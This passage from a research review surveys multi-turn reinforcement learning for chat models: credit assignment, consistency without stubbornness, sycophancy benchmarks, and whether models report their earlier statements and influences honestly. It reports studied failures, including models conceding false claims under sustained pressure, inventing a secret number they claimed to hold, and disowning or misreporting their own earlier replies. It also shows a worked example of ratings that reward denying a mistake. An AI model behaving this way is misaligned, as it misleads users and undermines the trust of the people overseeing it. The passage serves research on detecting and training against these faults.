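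Stopping the continuations early reduces the cost. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, do this in a method called NeMo, which trains a 7-billion-parameter model to give emotional support. Their simulated user has a hidden emotional and cognitive state, and the simulator scores that state after every turn. At a chosen turn, the program restores the user's exact state, tries a reply, and runs the conversation forward by *h* turns. The reply's reward is

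*u*(*t* + *h*) − *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is the score of the user's state at turn *t*. NeMo calculates this for emotional relief and for clearer thinking, and weights the two by what the user currently needs. If one improves and the other gets worse, it weights them equally. It then compares the rewards of four replies to the same history.

Looking two turns ahead worked better than looking one or three ahead. Looking only one turn ahead misses delayed effects, such as a user who resists a suggestion at first and then accepts it. Bo and colleagues think that looking three ahead makes the result depend too much on later replies. The best number of turns probably varies with the task and the number of continuations, since averaging more continuations would reduce the noise from later turns.

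Training with NeMo raised the average score for the user's state from 58.9 to 79.1. RLVER, an earlier method that gives every turn of a conversation the same credit for improving the user's emotions, reached 66.9. A version of NeMo that used only the change from one turn to the next reached 75.4, so most of NeMo's advantage over RLVER didn't come from looking ahead. In a separate comparison with the same number of simulated turns, Bo and colleagues found that testing individual replies worked better than scoring whole conversations.

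The size of NeMo's lead over RLVER also depends on the simulated users. When Bo and colleagues changed how the users' needs shifted, the lead fell from 12.2 points to 3.5. Four human annotators still preferred NeMo's conversations on most of the qualities they rated.

Shani and colleagues warned that estimates from sampled continuations go out of date as training changes the model. NeMo addresses this problem by running new continuations during training, but it takes the histories from the untrained model, so covariate shift remains.

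*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) avoids simulation during training by mapping the possible conversations in advance. Its method, DialogGRPO, teaches a model to ask for missing information. A stronger model proposes several questions at each point, a simulated user answers, and the program records which facts the answers reveal. If two conversations have revealed the same facts, the program merges them into one state, regardless of the order of the questions. Each question's reward combines the number of new facts it reveals with the average outcome of paths sampled from the next state.

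Seven models, including frontier ones, asked a follow-up question less than 11% of the time on a sample of real queries that lacked important details. After training with DialogGRPO, a 27-billion-parameter model obtained the missing information on more than 88% of vague test queries, without asking needless questions when the query was complete.

This shortcut has two limits. The stronger model had access to the missing facts when it proposed questions, so the sampled paths show how well a conversation goes with an unusually well-informed questioner. Merging by facts also ignores how the user felt about being asked. Two conversations could uncover the same budget and dates, one after a single question and the other after six irritating ones, and only the length penalty would distinguish them.

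### Comparing turns from different conversations

Some environments score every turn, which removes the need for extra continuations, but each turn's score still needs a baseline. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which trains models to play users, averages the turn rewards in each conversation and uses the group's mean of those averages as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each turn's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a conversation has turn rewards of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6, and the group's mean is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The turns get advantages of 2.5, −1.5 and 0.5. These average 0.5, which is the advantage GRPO would have given the whole conversation, so the method redistributes credit among the turns without changing the average. Each turn still gets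 credit only for its own reward, so a useful question gets none for the good answer it makes possible later.

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines immediate and later effects. A judge model tracks how far a simulated user is from having three needs for empathy met, and each turn is rewarded for how much it reduces that distance. Rewarding a small remaining distance instead would give a poor reply a high score if earlier replies had already comforted the user.

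Suppose the distance starts at 10 and is 7, 8 and 3 after three replies. The immediate rewards are 3, −1 and 5. With γ at 0.95, the discounted returns are about 6.6, 3.75 and 5. The second reply made things worse, but its return is positive because it includes the discounted reward for the third. Its immediate reward is correctly negative. But an immediate reward would undervalue a reply that upset the user briefly and made a later improvement possible.

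MICA therefore averages two advantages. One compares each return with the returns at the same turn number in the group's other conversations. The other compares each immediate reward with the immediate rewards of all turns in the group. The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of emotional support in long conversations. The third column shows scores for a method that used only the immediate rewards.

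| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

GRPO used the same turn rewards as MICA but scored 8 to 30 points lower because it added them into one total for each conversation. Keeping the rewards separate by turn closes roughly 40–75% of that gap, and adding later effects closes the rest. Replacing the judge model used in training with either of two others changed the EMPA scores by less than 3 points.

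The gains are much smaller on tests that differ from the training. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 42.5 points on EMPA, whose simulator was also used for training, but by only 1.3 on EQ-Bench, another test of emotional intelligence. MICA also compares the fifth turn of one conversation with the fifth of another, although one user may already be calm and the other in tears. It depends on a trustworthy score at every turn, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge is hard to get outside a simulator.

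Grouping turns by situation makes the comparison fairer. Two free-text conversations almost never contain the same words, so in State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), Bao and colleagues have the model write a short hidden note before each action. The note records what the task requires, what information is still missing, and what the last few tool calls returned. STAGPO groups turns whose notes match on the pending task, the kinds of detail already known, and the result of the last tool call. Turns from two restaurant bookings can match even if one booking is for two people and the other for six.

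A turn's final advantage is GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation plus a term that compares the turn's discounted return with the average for that situation. In the trip example, a reply that corrects the hotel would be compared with other replies to a user who had just objected to a hotel. Most turns didn't have enough matches and kept the ordinary GRPO advantage, but the share with a match grew from 30% early in training to 48% at the end.

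Bao and colleagues tested STAGPO on booking tasks in which a program replaced about 40% of the users' sentences with "[inaudible]". A 2-billion-parameter model completed 76.8% of the tasks after STAGPO and 72.0% after GRPO. A 4-billion-parameter model completed 81.5% and 74.8%. In another part of the study, three runs of one GRPO setup on these tasks differed by as much as 6.1 points, so the smaller gain could be partly luck. STAGPO also began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning that the GRPO models did not have. Another method with the same fine-tuning did much worse than STAGPO or GRPO, which suggests that the fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the gain.

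Jiang, Li and colleagues instead group replies by meaning, using a method called Hindsight Policy Optimization. It converts each history and reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares those from successful conversations with those from all conversations. Replies with similar meanings get similar credit, so two wordings of the same question count as evidence about each other. They report that this makes training on long tasks more stable. When the trait is honesty about earlier turns, though, the method could give similar credit to a true reply and a false one, such as "I recommended the first hotel" and "I recommended the second hotel", because the sentences are nearly the same.

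### What the methods rewarded

Almost all of these experiments rewarded task success, general reply quality or emotional support. DialogGRPO rewarded finding out what the user wanted, which helps a model give good advice but is not one of the four traits that take many interactions to observe. None rewarded a model for keeping a justified position, reporting its earlier statements truthfully, or leaving users better able to manage alone. The car-sale experiment rewarded a high price, which a model might get by informing the customer or by pressuring them.

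The algorithms could be used with a different reward. For example, a developer could replace the price with a score for consistency and leave the rest of MTPO unchanged. Assigning credit to each turn more precisely would then help the model learn consistency faster, but it would also help a model learn to exploit a badly chosen reward.

A harder limit is that none of the methods described here assigns credit across sessions. Their conversations with simulated users were short, from five turns in REFUEL to a maximum of 30 for the larger models in MICA, and each method stops counting consequences when the conversation ends. The formula for Q could include later sessions, but somebody would have to link each user's sessions and measure the result. If the club treasurer had five sessions of 20 turns and was then tested once on doing a budget alone, GRPO would spread that result evenly over 100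 replies.

Comparing replies more precisely would require returning to the same moment and trying a different reply. A developer can do this with a simulated user by restoring an earlier state, but the real treasurer can't forget what he has learned and go through the month again. With real users, a developer would have to give different groups different versions of the model and compare the results. The developer could then learn which version left people more capable, but not which of the 100 replies made the difference.

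## Can training make a model consistent without making it stubborn?

A developer could use a consistency score as the reward in any of these methods, but consistency covers three different requirements. A model should not contradict what it said earlier in the conversation. If it says it has made a secret choice, such as the answer to a riddle, the choice should stay the same until the end. And it should change its position when, and only when, someone gives it a good reason. Training can improve one of these without improving another. The easiest reward to build, one for repeating an earlier answer, discourages the model from changing its position even when it has good reason to.

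### Contradicting an earlier statement

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on a consistency score. Their models played the user, not the assistant. Developers use simulated patients and students to train and test chat models, but the simulated users often fall out of character. A simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a single turn.

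Abdulhai and colleagues gave each simulated user a written description and measured the user's consistency in three ways. Below, *J*(*x*, *y*) is 1 if a judge model finds that the line *y* is consistent with *x*, and 0 if it finds a conflict.

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description *P*, or the average of *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ) over all lines *r*ₜ.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with no earlier line. For each line *r*ₜ, it takes the lowest *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ) over all earlier lines *r*ᵢ, and then averages.
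- Q&A consistency uses a set of questions about the character. After each turn, the judge checks whether the answers that the conversation implies match those in the description.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each line received its own prompt-to-line score, so they didn't have to divide one final score among the turns. Compared with the untrained model, prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. It stayed high as conversations grew to 60 turns. Overall, they report that training cut inconsistency by more than 55%.

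Rewarding a model at every turn can keep it consistent with a fixed description. That suits a simulated patient, who shouldn't recover in one turn, but an assistant has to respond to what it learns. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may penalise justified changes of tone or perspective.

Line-to-line consistency would make a poor reward, although it looks closer to what an assistant needs. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong date for a concert in its first reply, corrects it in the fourth, and mentions the right date in every reply through the tenth. Replies 4 to 10 all conflict with the first, so seven of the nine scored replies fail and the conversation gets 0.22. Repeating the wrong date throughout would have earned a perfect 1. Fixing this would require the judge to ignore statements that the model has openly withdrawn.

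The judge also has to find the contradictions. *VISTA* (2025) gives the example of an assistant persona whose brother lives "out of town" in one claim and "in the city" in another. The claims could describe two different brothers if read separately. Giving the judge the surrounding dialogue raised its F1 score for detecting contradictions by 9.3 points with GPT-4o and 61.2 with GPT-5. Short tests also miss many contradictions. In the storytelling tests of *When Stories Evolve* (2026), stopping after 10 steps would have missed 37% of the contradictions that one group of models produced by step 20 and 56% of those produced by a group of frontier models.

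A model can also avoid contradicting itself but fail to follow what was agreed earlier. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) used a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all be met at once, to distinguish these faults. After structured feedback, the four open models it tested rarely contradicted themselves. Most of their remaining errors were answers that made sense on their own but left out an earlier commitment, like a workable travel plan without the agreed rest day.

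### Keeping a choice that nobody wrote down

In a game of twenty questions, a model can change its secret animal without anyone noticing. If it has said only that the animal is large and furry, it can switch from a polar bear to a panda, and its earlier answers will all still be true.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would switch its secret choice during a guessing game. They gave the model ten numbers or ten named things, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask yes-or-no questions. After each turn they copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked the model which item it had picked. The original conversation continued without that question, so the model never saw its earlier answers to it.

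The drift rate is the number of times the named target changed, divided by the number of turns. When the targets were numbers, it was 17% for Seed-1.6, 38% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 43% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they were named things, it ranged from 11% to 38%. Most models switched at least once in every game. GPT-4o never visibly contradicted itself, so a judge who read only its games would have called it consistent.

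Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on number games in two ways. One was ordinary training to predict the probe answers in games without visible contradictions. The other penalized the model according to how far its current probabilities for the ten numbers were from those at the first probe, as measured by KL divergence.

| Training | Drift rate | Games with a visible contradiction |
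|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% |
| Predicting probe answers | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| KL penalty | 14.0% | 100% |
| Both | 14.5% | 95.2% |

The KL penalty made the model name the same number more often, but its yes-or-no answers still contradicted each other in every game. Predicting probe answers had nearly the opposite effect. A model can therefore give a stable answer to "Which number did you pick?" without using that number in the rest of the conversation.

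These models are old, and more capable ones might switch less often. A more basic doubt is whether the model has chosen a number at all before writing it down. The model works only from the transcript, which doesn't contain the number. In principle, a network could derive the same number from the opening messages each time it reads them, and the KL penalty may push it towards doing so. If it doesn't, each probe may produce a new choice instead of revealing an old one.

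*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reports a similar explanation from a model. When asked about its secret word, the model replied that it had not stored one and had been checking each guessed letter against any word that would fit the board. A model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits how chat models receive their input.

Current products still have the problem. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) reports five number-guessing games with ChatGPT, which said each time that it had picked a number. When asked to reveal the number, it made one up in four of the games and said in the other that it had forgotten. Five games are too few to give a reliable rate. The application can fix the problem without training by storing the choice outside the model. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that models kept to their target when it was in the context.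 The same fix would work for a quiz with hidden answers or a negotiator's private lowest price.

### Holding a position under pressure

An assistant can at least see the positions it has already stated, because they are in the transcript. But having already answered affects models differently. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images, with a user asserting a wrong answer either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered correctly. When the model had answered first, Grok 4.2 gave in less often (11% instead of 37%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in more often (51% instead of 40%).

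*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how long models resist a user who keeps arguing for a false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who was sure, for example, that traffic lights detect cars by weight. It answered each of the model's replies with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false factual premise, and half contained a stereotype. A conversation counted as collapsed when the model asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth, so partial concessions did not count. The table shows the percentage of conversations that had collapsed by turns 5 and 25.

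| Model | False premise, turn 5 | False premise, turn 25 | Stereotype, turn 5 | Stereotype, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The false-premise figures include two to eight questions per model on which the first reply missed the error. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its score. Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so these stress-test results don't estimate how often models give in during ordinary use.

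Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better than they defended facts because safety training penalises endorsing stereotypes, while no comparable training teaches a model to defend a fact. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position on 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 22% for plain disagreement and 20% for fallacious arguments. Where the model's reasoning was visible, it still contained the correct position in 50–89% of collapses, so teaching the model more facts wouldn't have helped in those cases.

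The user in *SPINE* is always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score if its first answers were right.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with separate rules for resisting pressure and for updating on evidence. In one example, a team lead is convinced that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that the intent is unproven if the team lead only insists, but change its view if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Other rules cover faults such as undeserved praise, and a separate scale measures whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings. A simulated user sends five messages in each of 500 scenarios.

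With an ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 failed 26% of the sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra 27%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 42%, GLM 5.3 55% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 64%. These rates overstate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. The most common fault was giving in to pressure, which occurred in 33% of scenarios on average. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

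Telling the models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy in some of them. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27% to 3%. But Gemini's rate of failing to acknowledge the user's feelings properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and warmth, lowered Gemini's sycophancy rate to 25% without this side effect. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

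No model broke the rule about updating on evidence in any of the 16 test runs. This is only partly reassuring, because the evidence in those scenarios may have been too clear to ignore. Models do less well when they have to work out what a new fact implies. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while receiving clues over several turns. When a new clue ruled out their last answer, 14 open models repeated it 29–65% of the time, and four frontier models did so 15–29% of the time.

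### Why a reward for sameness teaches the wrong trait

SYCON-Bench, a 2025 test that supplied many of *SPINE*'s questions, has a user push back for five rounds and records when and how often the model changes sides. In its debate setting, the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement each round. Pulipaka and colleagues object that the user never gives a valid reason, so the test counts every change of position as a failure.

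Pulipaka and colleagues applied SYCON-Bench's scoring to 55 of their own scenarios in which the user brings good evidence partway through. GPT-5.6 Luna changed sides in 25 of them, and SYCON-Bench's method counted all 25 as flips. Their own judge found no fault with 14 of these conversations, and in the other 11 it flagged something other than the change of position. It also found nine conversations in which the model accommodated the user throughout without changing sides, which a count of flips can't detect.

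SYCON-Bench was not designed for these scenarios, and it remains a reasonable measure of persistence. The trouble would start if a developer used its score as a reward. Take a model that has estimated the value of a flat for its seller:

| What the seller says | What the model does | Is this right? | Reward for sameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was hoping for more." | Keeps its estimate | Yes | 1 |
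| "I was hoping for more." | Raises its estimate | No | 0 |
| "The surveyor found that the roof leaks." | Keeps its estimate | No | 1 |
| "The surveyor found that the roof leaks." | Lowers its estimate | Yes | 0 |

Keeping the estimate always has the higher advantage, which is right when the seller gives a bad reason to change it but wrong when the reason is good. Training would therefore teach the model to ignore the surveyor as well as the seller's disappointment.

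Scoring all four cases correctly is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose that 80% of the objections in the training data are bad. A model that never changes its answer is right 80% of the time. A model that tells good reasons from bad ones 75% of the time, and acts on its judgement, is right only 75% of the time. Training would therefore favour ignoring every objection until the model's judgement became more than 80% accurate. If half the objections were good, ignoring them all would be right only 50% of the time, so training would favour using judgement from the start.

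Advice is harder to score than a valuation, because a feeling can justify one change to the advice but not another. Ana's dread of the phone call is a reason to suggest that she write to her brother instead, but a much weaker reason to suggest that she delay contacting him.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects both yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. After a model answered a question, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or supplied a reference note with supporting evidence. A model yielded if it abandoned a correct answer under pressure, and updated if it corrected a wrong answer after reading the note. The researchers trained four small open models on pairs of replies that taught resistance to pressure, updating, or both. The table shows the changes for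 Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points, on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Resistance only: yielding | Resistance only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Checking claims | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

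Training for resistance alone always reduced yielding in this model, but on claim-checking it eliminated more good updating than bad yielding. Training for both resistance and good updating was clearly better, though it still increased yielding on the reasoning problems. Across the four models, training for both did not improve both behaviours at once in 7 of 16 cases. Qwen3 8B, which yielded only 17% of the time before training, yielded more on all four sets after training for resistance alone. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which helps explain why it is hard to change one without the other.

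Frontier models show a similar link between following users and following reliable sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared how often models adopted an answer when the user suggested it and when it came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78% of the time and the source 98%. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the source 27%. Prompts that warned models only about deferring to users also made them follow the reliable source less.

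A developer who measured only deference to users would have seen that Opus 5 resisted them, but missed how rarely it accepted correction from anyone else. These figures don't prove that Opus 5 is stubborn, because half of the suggested answers were wrong, and a model confident in its own correct answer has some reason to doubt even a textbook.

Training a model to be consistent need not make it stubborn. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, replaced the single reward with five terms that reward resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, avoiding mere agreement, and being factually correct. Rewarding consistency is less dangerous alongside the other terms, because a model that ignores new evidence loses points on them. The training also reduced, by up to 17 points, one form of sycophancy that it had not covered. *Suppressing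 Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's attention from words that apply pressure to words that carry information. Averaged over five models, this lowered the rate of following pressure by 18.8 points compared with the best alternative, and raised correct updating by 5.5 points when a message contained both pressure and evidence.

*Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) argues that a reward for resisting pressure and accepting evidence still doesn't teach a model whom to trust. If the model should update on every message with a citation in the training data, it may learn to give way to anything that looks like a citation. The data therefore also need cases in which the model should reject evidence because it comes from a source known to be unreliable.

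### The same answer in separate conversations

A model can hold its position within every conversation and still tell two people opposite things. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models about pairs of events or places, one pair at a time, such as which of two people was born first. They then checked whether the answers could all be true together. For example, if A comes before B and B before C, then C can't come before A. For most of the larger models, fewer than 20% of the answers conflicted with the best overall order, while some smaller models reached almost 90%. They point out that a model can be consistent but inaccurate, for example by placing every country at the North Pole.

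Moral judgements are harder to compare. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models about moral dilemmas from a fixed ethical standpoint, varying only how they put the question. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. The variations also shifted the moral emphasis slightly, so some of the differences may have been justified.

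A rater who sees one conversation can't notice any of this, but training can compare conversations directly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe training on paired prompts, which are two versions of a request that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. One version might ask a multiple-choice question, and the other might add "I think the answer is B". In the simplest method, bias-augmented consistency training, the original model answers the plain version. Training then makes that answer, *y*, more likely for the other version, *x*, by minimising

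−log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Nobody has to label the right answer, and one reply can serve many pairs. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a set of 14,222 training pairs that needed only 4,998 model-written answers.

The method reduces sycophancy, but it has the same flaw as a reward for sameness. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four versions of it on two small models. All four made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much. The suggestions in the training data were wrong 80% of the time. Even when a suggestion was right, the training target often disagreed with it, because the target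 was the model's own answer without the suggestion.

Whether this is a fault depends on how much weight a bare suggestion deserves. "I think it's B" contains no argument, so a model that ignores it when B is right has not rejected a good reason. But the training didn't teach the models to judge suggestions. Gupta and colleagues tried training targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right, and these mostly weakened the whole effect. They also describe work by Wang and colleagues, who made the suggestion right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether it was right or wrong. Those models still did well when the suggestion was right.

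The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced how often the model followed wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. In a real conversation, users usually object after the model's first answer, so a model could pass a test that resembles its training and still give in to users.

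Paired training can also spread a model's existing faults, because it uses the model's own replies as targets. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Africa and Mani in which such training made already sycophantic models more sycophantic.

A developer must also decide what should stay the same in each pair. Two users who ask for the capital of Australia should get the same answer. But if a brother and sister each describe the same quarrel and ask who was in the wrong, a consistent judgement may require telling one "you were" and the other "you weren't". Training for identical replies would reward a model for telling both of them "you weren't".

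## Can a model be trained to be honest about what it said before?

A model that changes its advice for a good reason should still be able to say what it advised before. Suppose it suggested that the man whose mother uses a wheelchair book a hotel with steps at the door. He might ask which hotel it suggested, why it did so, or whether the suggestion was good. A month later, in a new session, he might ask what it suggested last time. The model has different evidence for each answer.

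| What he asks | What the model can consult | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which hotel did you suggest? | The transcript | Older turns that the application has cut |
| Was it a good suggestion? | The transcript, general knowledge and anything he has said since | Facts about the hotel |
| Why did you suggest it? | The transcript, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before replying | Hidden reasoning that the application has dropped, and most of the computation behind the reply |
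| What did you suggest last month? | Stored notes or passages from old sessions | Whatever the memory system did not keep |

A model's report of what it said before is false if it conflicts with the evidence in the model's input, but a model without that evidence can't know what it said. Training can blur this difference. A rater with the full transcript may mark down the true statement "I can't see that part of our conversation" as unhelpful, and so teach the model to guess. The rater therefore needs to see exactly what the model saw, with the same parts of the transcript cut.

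### Reporting what it said

Per-response feedback can train accurate reports of earlier statements if the rater scrolls up to check, but users who rate by satisfaction may not. Suppose the model told the man that the hotel had level access, and he now asks whether it said so. It can admit the mistake, or claim that it told him to ask the hotel. Say that an admission gets a rating of 0.6 from everyone, while the denial gets 0.8 from users who don't scroll up and 0.1 from those who do. If 20% scroll up, the denial averages

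0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Training on these ratings favours the denial until about 29% of users check. In the experiments with simulated thumbs ratings, the same pressure taught a model to lie about a failed booking. It can also teach a model to apologise for a mistake it didn't make, when a user misremembers the conversation and is pleased to hear that the model was at fault.

Few tests directly measure how often models deny or misquote their own earlier statements. One of Pulipaka and colleagues' scoring rules is similar, but it covers what the user said. A model breaks the rule by inventing, exaggerating, misattributing or dismissing what the user shared. On average, eight current models broke it in 2% of the relevant scenarios with an ordinary prompt and in 15% when the prompt told them to put accuracy first. That instruction reduced sycophancy but made the models less accurate about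 what the user had said.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to denial by asking models whether they had written earlier assistant messages. In one experiment, they asked harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and sometimes inserted text arguing for the option it normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned a reply it had written. Results on longer transcripts varied with the model and the material. Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding work from other models', but did little better than chance on chat logs. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost all the coding work it was shown, including most of its own successful work. Some other models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work.

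A model that disowns a message it wrote is making a false report, but it can't easily tell whether it wrote the message. The transcript shows that an assistant message exists but not which model wrote it, and Wang and colleagues found that models relied on superficial cues such as formatting to recognize their own writing. A model can still honestly say that the message appears in the conversation as its reply, which is what matters to a man who booked a hotel because of that message.

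### Admitting that it was wrong

To say whether an earlier answer was right, a model has to judge it again, and models tend to be lenient with their own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct an error in their own output with how well they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. The shortfall, which it calls a blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. Adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, so these models could find many of their errors but usually didn't check for them.

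*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found the same leniency when models rated code. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their ratings separated working from failing code with a score of 0.99 when a user presented the code in a new conversation, but 0.92 when the code was in the model's own previous turn.

A model that doesn't correct an error it can recognise might seem to be hiding it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) looked for such failures in three small models. They asked the models to name, for example, a politician born in New York City, and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They kept only the cases where the model, asked separately where that person was born, contradicted its first answer. When the models continued writing after these wrong answers, they retracted at most about a quarter of them.

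Yang and Jia then trained a simple classifier on unrelated questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activations. It predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Shifting the activations towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including right ones, and shifting them towards "right" almost stopped retractions. So when the models failed to retract a wrong answer, it was mostly because they represented it as correct at that moment, not because they were concealing an error they had registered.

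Ordinary training on single replies can reduce this kind of failure. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers followed by a statement of whether they were correct. The share of wrong answers the model retracted rose from 26% to 85% on one set of questions and from 15% to 90% on another. On the first set, the share of retractions that withdrew a correct answer also rose, from 10% to 22%. The test questions were of the same kind as the training questions, and the model retracted its answers immediately. It may be harder to train a model to admit an error ten turns later, to a user who has already acted on the answer.

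### Saying what influenced an answer

An experimenter can check a model's reasons by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes, which a rater can't do by reading the transcript. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Did the Model Use That?* to test and train what they call self-attribution. They gave models factual questions along with a possible answer, presented, for example, as a user's suggestion. The model had to end its reply with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none".

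To test whether a suggestion had influenced the model, they removed it and sampled four new answers. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the suggested answer in at most one of the four new samples. They counted it as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or if the model gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four samples anyway. They did not score cases in between. If a user suggests Canberra as the capital of Australia and the model would have said Canberra anyway, the correct final line is "none".

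They scored the final lines by balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model credits influential information and how often it refrains from crediting the rest. A model that always credits the user, never does, or guesses gets 0.5. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini erred in the other direction, disclosing 71% of influential suggestions but also crediting 65% of those that had made no difference, so its final line gave little indication of whether a suggestion had mattered. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55% of influential suggestions and credited 23% of the others.

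The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own replies and corrects only the last line to match the measured influence. Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and its answers were right about as often as before. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Training on shuffled labels left Qwen3 8B at 0.50, so the gain did not come from learning the format alone.

The headline scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. A rule that attributes an answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two match would score 0.76–0.89 without examining any influence, because a model seldom gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion led it there. The better test uses only answers that match the suggestion, where this rule does no better than chance. On that test, the three main models scored 0.69–0.82 after training, clearly above chance.

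Training on one kind of information did not teach the model to report influence in general. The table shows Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy. The four kinds in the last column were user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers.

| Where the suggested answer came from | Untrained | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
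| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Question metadata (not in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Claimed expertise (not in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
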